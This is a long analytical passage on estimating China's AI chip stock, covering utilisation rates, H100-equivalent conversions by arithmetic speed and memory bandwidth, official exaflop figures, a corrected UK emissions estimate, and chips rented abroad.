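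ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites an estimate by the Chinese outlet TMTPost that AI data centres delivered 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024, of which customers used 560 million, or 32%. (A card is a chip on its circuit board.) That is equivalent to about 390,000 cards available around the clock, with about 130,000 of them in use (calculated for this reference). The estimate comes closer than the other reports to measuring a fleet, but it covers an unusual period. Many Chinese companies had stopped training their own models, and demand for inference had not yet grown enough to replace that work.

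The same article says that privately held computing resources generally have a utilisation of no more than 5%. This figure probably doesn't apply to AI chips, because The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gives the same figure, from China's State Information Centre, as the usage of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers.

### Nobody has published a national measurement

No published source appears to measure how busy a whole country's AI chips are. The Chinese government may have the data for a partial answer. ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) reports a speech by Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute. He said that 70% of the country's computing resources were in a real-time database, used by the National Data Administration, that shows each centre's operating status. A year earlier, a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025)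 reported that the state planning agency was assessing data centres across the country.

Even an incomplete database could improve on the existing guesses. Suppose it covered 70% of the country's compute and showed that 40% of those chips were busy. The other 30% could be fully idle, fully busy or anything in between, so the national figure would lie between 28% and 58% (calculated for this reference). The top of that range is about twice the bottom, compared with three times for Corvino's 10–30%. The database would still miss chips in boxes and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and "operating status" might only mean that a centre is switched on.

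### The two utilisation steps overlap

Corvino defines whole-fleet utilisation as the share of chips "doing anything at a given moment", like the 30% in the small cluster above. But he divides his minimum installed base of 558,000 H100e by this share, even though much of that base is idle by his own account, including the 45% of inference chips that are not processing requests and a training pool that is unused for eight months of the year.

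To use the 20% as he defines it, he should have divided the number of chips at work:

- The training pool of 128,000 H100e runs for a third of the year at 80%, which averages about 34,000 at any moment.
- Together with 237,000 running inference, that makes 271,000.
- 271,000 ÷ 20% = about 1.4 million H100e.

That is half his published total. His utilisation range of 10–30% would give totals of 0.9 to 2.7 million, so even the lowest utilisation gives slightly less than his central estimate of 2.8 million. If 271,000 of 2.8 million were at work, utilisation across the whole fleet would be 9.7%, which is below the range he considers plausible.

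Of his reasons for the 20%, only chips in transit and new clusters still starting up are clearly not counted elsewhere, and both concern deployment. His assumption of four months a year already covers training hardware that is idle between runs, and the 55% already allows for at least part of the reserve capacity.

### A reading that keeps the 2.8 million

Corvino's arithmetic works if 20% is the share of acquired chips that are deployed. The 558,000 would then be the chips in service, busy or not, and the remaining 2.2 million would be in warehouses, in transit, in unfinished clusters or in data centres that never used them. The calculation would not count anything twice, but his phrase "doing anything at a given moment" would be wrong.

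Four-fifths of China's chips would have to be out of service, which normal delays can't explain. According to 周 and 唐, China's official AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026. At that rate, a deployed share of 20% implies that the average chip waits about 19 months between purchase and start-up. Epoch AI's delays of half a quarter to two quarters would put the share at 60–88% (both the 19-month wait and this range were calculated for this reference). If China had deployed 70% of its chips, roughly as Google and Meta had in Epoch AI's model, Corvino's 558,000 would imply a stock of only 800,000.

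Abandoned or empty sites could lower the deployed share much further than delays do. To show this, an analyst would need data that nobody has published: purchase and start-up dates for a good sample of Chinese clusters, including those of local governments, and a count of chips in storage or in closed halls. The count would have to be in H100e, since a warehouse of weak chips adds little to the national total. It would also have to exclude idle training chips and reserve capacity, which Corvino's earlier steps already cover.

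ChinaTalk's own chip count is evidence against this reading. It includes about a million H100e that Chinese firms rent abroad, almost twice the 558,000 that could be in service anywhere under this reading. Companies rarely rent uninstalled chips, though some of those clusters may not have been running yet. If Corvino means only chips that China has bought, his 2.8 million should be compared with the 1.8 million H100e that remain in the count after the rented chips are excluded.

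### Whether the shortage of 2026 makes the old rates obsolete

Most of the reports of idle chips date from 2024 and 2025, and China's token counts have grown enormously since. In June 2026, Tang Daosheng, the head of Tencent's cloud business, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had never had quite enough computing power and that limited supply was holding back token use. Tencent therefore has little reason to leave chips in a warehouse. Its capital spending rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target because for a long time the company couldn't buy the chips it wanted. Yicai Global reports that in November a manager in Tencent's financial cloud business said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, though he sells computing power and so has an interest in saying this.

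But there is still a surplus. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced chips in July 2026 alongside underused lower- and mid-tier ones. She attributes the idle capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Zheng, describing the same split from an operator's side, says that training needs large clusters while inference can use small groups of chips. He adds that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at others, and that the places with cheap power have few customers.

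The rates from 2024 and 2025 are therefore probably out of date for the best chips but may still hold for the weakest. A national estimate in H100e depends more on the best chips, because each counts for more. Chips made in China are 32% of ChinaTalk's supply-side total. If those chips were busy 20% of the time once deployed and all others 60%, the average for deployed compute would be 47%. If 70% of all chips were deployed, whole-fleet utilisation would be 33%, just above the top of Corvino's range (calculated for this reference, with illustrative rates).

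At 33% utilisation, a stock of 2.8 million H100e would have about 920,000 in use at any moment, more than three times the 271,000 in Corvino's workload count. If the shortage has made Chinese companies use their chips this fully, then either China has far fewer chips than ChinaTalk counted or its chips do far more work than Corvino listed.

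## Conversion factors: from chips, tokens and exaflops to one unit

Whether 2.8 million H100e is too many chips for the work on Nick Corvino's list depends on how much work a chip does. To answer that, an analyst needs conversion factors, the numbers that turn one quantity into another. Estimates of China's compute use them to turn chip models into H100e, tokens into chip-hours and official exaflops into chips. A different but defensible factor can double or halve the result. (Conversions and totals below are calculations for this reference from published figures and chip specifications, unless the text credits them to a source.)

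### What an H20 is worth

Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's speed, so China's 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's chip count. But the H20 has higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which stored data reaches the chip's processing circuits, at 4.0 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. By that measure, each H20 is worth 1.19 H100s, and the same chips add 1.8 million H100e.

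Both ratios are correct because a chip answers a request in two stages. It first processes all the input tokens together, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each number it reads from memory. It then writes the output one token at a time, rereading the model's weights for each token and doing only a little arithmetic with each weight. Arithmetic speed therefore limits the input stage, and memory bandwidth limits the output stage.

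On the day in February 2025 for which DeepSeek published its traffic, processing input took about 42% of its server time and generating output took 58%. If input were limited only by arithmetic speed and output only by memory bandwidth, an H20 would process that traffic at about 30% of an H100's speed, and China's H20s would equal about 450,000 H100e. An operator that also owns faster chips can get more out of its H20s by using them only for output.

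| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e by operations | H100e by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,470 | 3.2 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

(The 910C's speed is the value that ChinaTalk's chip count implies if a 910C counts twice as much as a 910B, since it joins two similar processors.)

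ChinaTalk counts the H20s and Huawei's chips as about 930,000 H100e, a third of its total for China. The same chips come to about 2.7 million H100e when compared by memory bandwidth. Most of the rest are probably full-strength Nvidia chips, for which the two measures give closer results. If the rest count the same under both measures, China's total rises from 2.8 million to about 4.6 million H100e.

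### Number formats and links between chips

Halving the number of bits a chip uses to store each number roughly doubles its operations per second. Developers have tended to use 16 or 32 bits for training and 8 or 4 for inference, according to the British government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025). Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit ratings changes a chip count little, because the H100, H20 and B200 all slow down by half. Switching to 4-bit ratings would make a B200 count as about 4.5 H100e instead of 2.3, because Blackwell chips like the B200 have circuits for 4-bit numbers and older Nvidia chips don't.

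ChinaTalk argues that 8-bit comparisons hide this advantage of newer chips, which would matter most for the United States. It also lists the B200 at roughly 10,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches that speed only by skipping zeros, and its dense rating is about half as high. An analyst who copied the figure would count every B200 as five H100e.

The H100e unit also does not account for interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. According to ChinaTalk, eight B200s can read their own memories at a combined 64 TB/s but exchange data with each other at only 14.4 TB/s. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to combine their results at every step, so slow links leave them idle.

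ChinaTalk illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. The first has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, concentrated in a few data centres. The second has 7 million chips, mostly weak ones like the H20, and its 50,000 best are scattered over several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country could train the next generation of leading models. Its argument about links is sound, but its claim that the second country would be short of memory bandwidth is doubtful. An H20 has more memory bandwidth than an H100, so several million of them would have far more in total than the first country's chips.

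Chinese operators have reported training models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the state research institute CAICT, China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 km apart at over 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster, and China Mobile reached 98% with a model of 70 billion parameters. These were demonstrations by companies that sell computing power, and 70 billion parameters is small for a leading model. CAICT says that pre-training a model of 100 billion parameters or more takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. Much smaller centres are enough to serve models to users, or to train and adapt models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer.

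China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips each at the end of 2025, according to Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, so together they held at least 420,000 chips. The number of chips in those clusters is a better guide than the national total to how many leading models China can train at once.

### When to publish two totals

An analyst should give a conversion factor a range when it is unknown, but the H20's factor can be calculated from its public specifications. It is 0.15 for arithmetic and 1.19 for memory bandwidth.

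If an analyst treated those two numbers as the ends of a 90% interval on a log scale, the H20s would have a median of about 630,000 H100e. That is almost three times too high for training and almost three times too low for generating output, and more research would not narrow the interval. The analyst should instead publish one total by operations and another by bandwidth, and explain which questions each is suited to.

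Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS paper on smuggling, has converted the chips he expects China to acquire in 2026 into equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips. He forecasts 320,000 B300-equivalents by operations and 670,000 by memory bandwidth. He expects legally bought H200s to make up about 60% of the compute and Huawei's domestic chips about 25%. The bandwidth figure is higher partly because an H200 has 60% of a B300's bandwidth but less than half its arithmetic speed. His 90% interval for the operations figure runs from 150,000 to 600,000, so the bandwidth figure lies above it. The interval describes his uncertainty about China's purchases and isn't meant to cover the choice of conversion measure.

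The choice of measure could also decide which exports are legal. ChinaTalk describes the SCALE Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 by John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China. The bill would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chip China can make at scale. If that chip is the 910C, the H20 would qualify on arithmetic speed, where it reaches a fifth of the 910C's level, but not on memory bandwidth, where it reaches 125%.

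### Whether Huawei's chips deliver their rated speed

Huawei's chips need a range of conversion factors, because outsiders don't know how much of their rated speed users get. ChinaTalk says the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 for training, but its own chip count converts each 910C to about five times as many H100e as an H20. If each 910C counted as 0.15 H100e, the 650,000 in the count would equal about 97,000 H100e instead of 480,000, and the national total would fall by about 14%.

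This would be a very poor result for the 910C. An H20 can't exceed its own peak, so a 910C that trains no faster than an H20 is using at most 20% of its peak, and realistically closer to 10%. CAICT considers 40–50% of peak a good result for training and says most clusters do worse. DeepSeek's V3 training run achieved about 17% on Nvidia chips, so a figure near 10% on Huawei's is conceivable. But ChinaTalk offers no measurement, and the comparison may be out of date.

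Software accounts for much of the uncertainty. China Telecom engineers tuned the software on a Guangdong cluster of Huawei Ascend chips serving a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. CAICT reports that each chip then handled 2.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as before, although its rated speed was unchanged. A conversion factor for Huawei's chips therefore has to include a guess about how well Chinese companies have adapted their software, and that can change within months.

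### Tokens to chip-hours

DeepSeek's published figures for one day are a good check on Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, because they cover real traffic on chips that ChinaTalk counts as one H100e each. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 H800s to process about 776 billion tokens in 24 hours, or 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour. That is 22 times Corvino's rate.

Part of the difference may come from what counts as a token. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 56% of its input tokens, for example because many requests began with the same text, and reusing stored results takes very little compute. The rate falls to 10 million if these tokens are excluded, and to 3.9 million if only output tokens are counted but all the chips are included. The lower figure is still about five times what Corvino assumes.

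The balance between input and output matters as much as caching. At DeepSeek's published server speeds, a chip could process 33 million input tokens an hour, including cached ones, or generate 6.7 million output tokens. At those speeds, a chip running a coding assistant that reads twenty tokens for each one it writes would handle about 28 million tokens an hour in total. A chip running a reasoning model that writes ten tokens for each one it reads would handle about 7 million.

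Larger models are slower because each token takes more arithmetic. A model as efficient as DeepSeek's V3, with no stored input, would have to use about 460 billion parameters per token, compared with V3's 37 billion, for the rate to drop to 0.8 million. The leading American companies don't disclose their models' sizes, so Corvino's rate could be right for some very large ones. It is much too low for the models that Chinese companies are known to run most widely.

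Batch size, the number of requests a chip handles together, can have an even larger effect. To write one token for one user, the chips must read all 37 billion active parameters, or 37 gigabytes in 8-bit format. At 3.35 TB/s, that limits each chip to about 90 tokens a second, or 0.33 million an hour. When many users share a batch, the chips can read a parameter once and use it for several of them, which is how DeepSeek wrote output about twenty times faster than the single-user limit. A company running a private copy of a model for a few employees can't fill large batches, so its rate could easily be below Corvino's.

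The table applies different rates to the enterprise category and leaves the rest of Corvino's reasoning unchanged, including his comparisons of other companies with OpenAI and his guess that China uses 40% as much as America.

| Tokens per H100e-hour | American floor from OpenAI's customers (H100e) | Chinese enterprise use (H100e) | National total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 83,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 |
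| 0.8 million (Corvino) | 41,000 | 50,000 | 2.8 |
| 3.9 million (DeepSeek, output only) | 8,600 | 10,400 | 2.4 |
| 10 million (DeepSeek, without stored input) | 3,300 | 4,000 | 2.4 |
| 17.8 million (DeepSeek, all tokens) | 1,900 | 2,200 | 2.4 |

The national total hardly changes below the third row because enterprise use adds almost nothing to it by then. The rate would matter much more if Corvino's other categories also depended on it. If everything except surveillance and recommendations scaled with the rate, DeepSeek's rate of 17.8 million would reduce the national total to 1.4 million. That is an extreme case, since he evidently already used a higher rate for casual users, and video generation doesn't fit a token rate well.

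DeepSeek's rate also makes the official token count plausible, whereas 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour made it look impossible. At DeepSeek's rate, China's 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 would need about 330,000 H100e instead of 7.3 million, which is not far above the 237,000 that Corvino allows for all inference. OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute would need about 20,000 H100e. That is half of Corvino's minimum for American enterprise use, while the 0.8 million rate gives eleven times that minimum. (OpenAI's models may well be larger than DeepSeek's, so the true number is probably higher.) The 0.8 million rate is therefore the most likely source of these contradictions.

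It would be better to give chatbots, coding tools and private company systems separate conversion rates, because the rate differs between uses for known reasons. Widening the range around a single rate would miss most of these differences. Each rate would still need its own range to cover the model sizes and batch sizes that companies don't disclose. The rates also need a date, because the compute needed per token changes over time. DSIT cites an estimate that it could grow by up to 1.3 times a year as models become more complex, while better software and chips reduce it.

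### Official exaflops to chips

To turn China's official exaflops (EFLOPS) into H100e, an analyst divides by the speed of one H100 in the same number format. That speed is about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, so confusing the two formats doubles or halves the result.

| End of | Official capacity (EFLOPS) | Million H100e if 16-bit | Million H100e if 8-bit |
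|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 | 1.10 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 | 1.31 |

The best-known statements, as reported in the sources cited here, leave out the number format. Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry, announced the 788 exaflops at a conference in August 2025 (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS*, 2025). Another vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, gave the 1,590 at a press conference in January 2026 (China Daily, 2026) and the 1,882 in April (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026).

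Chinese-language documents specify the number format. CAICT labels the 788 exaflops "FP16" (16-bit floating point). Gao cites the National Data Administration's annual report, which uses the same label for the end-of-2025 capacity of 1.59 million petaflops. The label also appears with the 1,882 exaflops in the industry ministry's release on the first quarter of 2026, carried by China News Service (2026), and with the 2,185 exaflops in a Chinese report by Xinhua (2026). The Xinhua report also puts growth over the year at 177%, which matches a starting point of 788 exaflops, so the ministry seems to have kept to one series. The 16-bit column therefore applies to the first four rows, and almost certainly to September too.

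The label settles the number format, but the total is still uncertain by up to a factor of two. Nvidia advertises some chips at speeds that assume the chip skips zeros, which are twice the dense speeds. None of the statements specifies which kind of rating the officials added up. If they used the higher rating for every chip, the 1,590 exaflops would equal about 0.8 million H100e, half the figure for dense ratings. If only some of the chips have the higher rating, the total would fall between the two.

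It is also unclear which chips the figures cover. The ministry reports the exaflops beside the number of server racks in use, but doesn't say whether the exaflops count only chips in use. CAICT defines AI computing infrastructure as a public facility that provides computing services, which might exclude clusters that companies keep for themselves. Some local figures, such as Shenzhen's 62 exaflops, include capacity still under construction, and nobody explains whether the national total does too.

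The growth of the series is another reason for caution. Capacity at the end of September 2026 was 146% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026), which implies about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. Capacity must then have grown by 51% in the last three months of 2025. That increase of 536 exaflops equals about 540,000 H100e, nearly twice what China added in the following quarter. Operators may have hurried to finish projects by the end of the year. Officials may also have started to count sites they had previously missed, in which case part of the increase was not new capacity.

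### A British emissions estimate

The British government's evidence on AI compute includes a conversion that was wrong by a factor of hundreds. In an annex to its Compute Roadmap, published in July 2025, DSIT estimated the greenhouse gas emissions of AI in the UK. Its model estimates how many GPUs the country will need, converts that number to electricity use, and multiplies the result by the emissions per unit of electricity and several other coefficients. The annex reported 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of CO₂ "by 2035", or less than 0.05% of the country's projected emissions.

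Gabbatiss (2026), a journalist at the climate website Carbon Brief, found the problem in *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* by comparing the upper figure with the 11.2 gigawatts of AI computing in the annex's high-demand case. The comparison implied less than 2 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, while the government's target for the electricity grid was 50 grams by 2030. If those data centres ran 90% of the time, as Gabbatiss assumes, they would use about 88 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 4.4 million tonnes, 31 times the top of DSIT's range.

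DSIT declined to explain its analysis to Gabbatiss and then deleted it. In April 2026 it published a new range of 34 to 123 million tonnes over the ten years from 2025 to 2035, or 0.9–3.4% of projected emissions for the period. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), a list of the changes, gives "new analysis" as the reason and doesn't mention an error.

The new range is explicitly a ten-year total, while many readers took the old one to be for 2035 alone. DSIT also replaced its nine combinations of demand and electricity supply with four scenarios. The most optimistic case in the old version assumed a fully carbon-free grid by 2035. The new low scenario instead follows a path set by the government's climate advisers, and the high scenario assumes that the UK misses its 2050 climate target.

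Press reports put the increase at about a hundredfold. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) reached this figure by treating the old figures as annual and the new ones as ten-year totals. The new totals then average 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year, with the low end 136 times the old low end and the high end 87 times the old high end. Bambridge's *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (2026) also compares the new total with a forecast for 2035 alone.

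A chart in the July version suggests a simpler explanation. It covers 2025–2035, and its vertical axis, labelled "Thousands CO2", runs up to 160,000. If the unit was thousands of tonnes, a bar at 142,000 meant 142 million tonnes, but someone who overlooked the word "thousands" would have written 0.142 million. With that correction, the old range becomes 25 to 142 million tonnes, close to the new range of 34 to 123 million. DSIT has not confirmed this, but a thousandfold error would explain both ends of the old range. The new scenarios would then have changed the result only modestly.

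The annex also has loose conversions for compute. DSIT equates 1 gigawatt with about 1 million high-end GPUs, which assumes each draws 1,000 watts and nothing else in the data centre uses power. It equates 6.1 gigawatts with 12,000 exaflops without stating the number format, so the figure could mean 6.1 million H100s in 8-bit or 12.1 million in 16-bit. For two British supercomputers, it uses a rate of operations per watt about a thirtieth as high, probably because supercomputer rankings measure 64-bit arithmetic.

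The revised water estimate still looks wrong. DSIT now expects AI in the UK to consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres in 2035. The July version cited a global forecast of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres for AI in 2027, so even the low end of the UK range is at least fifteen times the global forecast. Divided by 88 billion kilowatt-hours, that low end is more than 1,000 litres per kilowatt-hour, while data centres typically use one or two. The thousandfold error that probably affected the emissions estimate may still be in the water estimate.

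## Category choices: what is included, left out or unknown

Conversion factors settle how much each chip counts for. An analyst also has to decide which chips and which uses to count, and that choice can change a total even if every measurement is perfect. In a study published in December 2026, Konstantin Pilz and Khan project that the United States will have about 11 times as much AI compute as China if they count chips by where they are, but 8.1 times as much if they count them by who uses them. (Totals, ratios and conversions below are calculations for this reference from published figures, unless the text credits them to a source.)

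### Location, ownership and use

Much of the difference between 11 and 8.1 presumably comes from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the American total were the same whether counted by location or by user, Chinese companies would have to use 36% more compute than China contains to explain the gap. The real adjustment is more complicated, because American companies also use chips in other countries and foreign companies rent chips in the United States.

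For the top five developers, Pilz and Khan estimate the American lead at 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18 (roughly 5 to 20 at 90%). Measured by memory bandwidth, their central estimate is 6.2 to 1.

Other ratios published in 2026 are harder to compare. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, writes that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity, but doesn't define capacity. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Goujon and Reynolds compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. They count one country by location and the other by use, so a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents is counted for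 both countries.

The estimated ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 doubles from 6 to 12 if the United States enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws export licences for Nvidia's H200. If the American total is the same in both cases, half of the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 would depend on remote access, smuggling and licensed H200 sales.

Counting chips by owner gives yet another total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes almost 4 million H100e of Google's own TPU chips to Google, although Google rents part of its compute to companies such as Anthropic. It also isn't always clear who uses a chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI counts the chips they use for this as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them. It does not count the chips on which Microsoft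 runs OpenAI's models as OpenAI's, because OpenAI did not pay for them. Epoch AI estimates that this choice may shift its figures by 10–25%.

Customs totals also depend on how each country classifies trade. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears as an import from Taiwan in China's records and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The figures also include ordinary servers, which share a customs code with AI servers, and leave out chips that stay in Malaysia for Chinese companies to rent.

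### Rented compute abroad

Rented chips are the hardest category to measure because they never enter China, and King knows of no cloud company that tells the public or the US government how much compute Chinese companies rent. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas.

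King therefore set bounds on the amount. For the upper one, she started with all the chips sold and removed those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

- Chip companies sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025.
- Without sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services, about 16 million remain.
- Without the compute that American frontier labs use at cloud companies, about 11 million remain.
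- After she sorts through Nvidia's remaining customers, which Epoch AI groups together as "Other", about 9 million are left.

In the third step she included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because operators need at least three to six months to test new chips and put them into service.

Her lower bound of 670,000 H100e is based on press reports of Chinese companies renting American compute. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that bound, if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of 1.03 million.

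The 9 million H100e is the amount available to rent, and King has no evidence that Chinese companies rent close to that much. Renting all of it would leave none for other customers, such as banks, universities and other start-ups. The cost also makes this implausible. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, the price that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, 9 million H100e would cost about $154 billion a year. The 670,000 would cost about $11 billion, close to Tencent's entire capital spending in 2025.

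An analyst who treated the two bounds as a 90% interval on a log scale would get a median of 2.5 million, nearly four times the figure King considers likely. Most of that increase would come from chips that other people are renting.

Neither bound is completely firm. The upper bound includes only chips sold by the end of 2025, and companies outside the cloud business can start renting chips out, as SpaceX/xAI did to Anthropic in 2026. The lower bound depends on whether the chips in the reported deals are already running. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a cluster of about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, or about 90,000 H100e, that ByteDance is "set to access". These chips should be counted as contracted, but not yet as working.

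A single site can also change the category's total substantially. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence to put one campus in Johor, Malaysia, at 584,000 H100e, but the owner of the chips is unknown. If Chinese companies rent the whole campus, it alone equals 87% of King's lower bound. Some of it may already be in ChinaTalk's total, which includes a large ByteDance cluster in Johor. An analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese companies use the whole campus, and a 50% chance that they use none of it, should include all of it in half the rounds of a simulation. Adding 292,000 H100e in every round would give the right average but far too narrow a range.

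Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large-scale training. ChinaTalk argues that they probably can't because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that the distance to a foreign data centre shouldn't prevent training, and that Chinese rules against exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about latency, since the delays that slow a training run are those between chips in the same cluster. Rented chips therefore belong in a total for training too, except where the data can't leave China.

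The American rule of November 2026 may shrink the category. It takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Nanos and colleagues describe reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If other customers replace those tenants, China's total falls when compute is counted by who uses it, but doesn't change when it is counted by location. For chips inside the United States, however, the bureau that runs the controls has few ways to restrict who rents them, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if its parent is foreign (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

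### Recommendations and cameras

Nick Corvino's workload count for ChinaTalk includes 30,000 running H100e for recommendation algorithms and 45,000 for surveillance, military-related and industrial systems. His two utilisation steps turn these into about 270,000 and 410,000 H100e of national stock. Without these two categories, his total would be 2.1 million H100e instead of 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk's chip count covers only data-centre accelerators, so it leaves out the small processors that do some of this work near the user or inside the camera. If half the recommendation work runs on these processors, the workload count includes about 136,000 H100e that the chip count excludes.

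A sensible rule for a total in H100e is to count only the work of chips that could switch to other AI work. A processor inside a camera can't help to train a language model, so the total should exclude its work. A data-centre accelerator that ranks videos for Douyin could do other AI work instead, so it should count. Weak data-centre chips, such as those from Alibaba's T-Head, should count too, because the conversion to H100e already allows for their low speed. A study of how much AI a country uses, or how much electricity AI takes, would need to include the cameras as well.

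Epoch AI excludes advertising recommendations from its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab because it wants to measure frontier AI and basic research. It acknowledges that the separation is imprecise, since it doesn't know how much of DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business. Comparing those figures with Corvino's total would include recommendations for China but not for the United States.

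Corvino also applies his 55% utilisation figure to recommendations, although that workload drops little overnight. If the chips running it are busy 80% of the time instead, his total falls by about 85,000 H100e.

### What the lists leave out

Analysts usually know in advance which way omitting a category will bias a total. The total will be too low if it leaves out existing chips and too high if it counts chips that no longer work. Most, but not all, of the omissions from ChinaTalk's two estimates seem small.

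| Omission | Effect on the total | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Small chipmakers such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise | Too low | Ten companies with 10,000 chips each, at 0.2 H100e per chip, would add 20,000 H100e |
| Shipments after mid-2025 by Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame | Too low | About 28,000 H100e if their sales to date have doubled |
| Pending orders for Nvidia's H200 | Too low once the chips arrive | Up to 75,000 H100e per customer, the reported licence limit |
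| Failed and retired chips | Too high | About 100,000 H100e if every A100 and A800 is out of service |
| Uses of AI that nobody thought of | Too low (workload count only) | About 90,000 H100e for every 10,000 running |

Pending orders could change the total most. If seven customers bought up to the limit that King reports, they would more than double the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count. But undelivered chips are not yet part of China's compute, so the total should carry a date, and a new one should be issued when they arrive. Smuggled chips may fail permanently more often than legal ones because Nvidia won't service a cluster of them, though ChinaTalk notes that other engineers may be able to repair some.

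The interval around the listed items doesn't account for omitted ones, so narrowing it with better data on the listed items makes it more misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst's list adds up to 1 million chips, with a 90% interval from 900,000 to 1.1 million, but misses another 150,000. Such an interval will contain the true total only about one time in five. If the analyst then researches the listed items until the interval is half as wide, it will contain the true total about one time in 2,000.

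Documented smuggling cases come to nearly 300,000 H100e, so verifying all of them would still leave more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 unaccounted for.

### An "other" line or a multiplier

Analysts can allow for missing items by adding a line labelled "other" or by multiplying the known total. If known rentals come to 670,000 H100e and an analyst thinks unknown rentals equal half that amount, an "other" line of 335,000 and a multiplier of 1.5 both give a total of about 1 million.

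When a journalist uncovers a new deal worth 90,000 H100e, the effect on the total depends on how the estimate accounts for unknown deals. With an "other" line, the analyst moves 90,000 from "other" to the known deals and the total stays the same. With a fixed multiplier of 1.5 on known deals, the total rises by 135,000, even if the multiplier was meant to cover exactly this kind of deal. An analyst who uses a multiplier therefore has to reconsider it after every discovery.

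A multiplier like ChinaTalk's for undiscovered rentals works when the missing items resemble the known ones. It makes less sense for military AI, because analysts can infer little about how much compute an army uses from the number of chatbot users. A separate "other" line is better for military AI, and the analyst has to justify its size directly.

An "other" category is most reliable when it is calculated as a remainder. Epoch AI can estimate Nvidia's total sales, subtract the customers it can identify and assign the rest to everyone else, so it doesn't have to guess how many customers it missed. Corvino has no such total for Chinese workloads. He says that surveillance, military-related AI, recommendations and "unknown unknowns" together make up about 32% of compute, but his figures for surveillance and recommendations alone already account for 32% of running inference, which leaves no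 room for unknown uses beyond whatever the 45,000 contains.

### Separate totals for choices, ranges for unknowns

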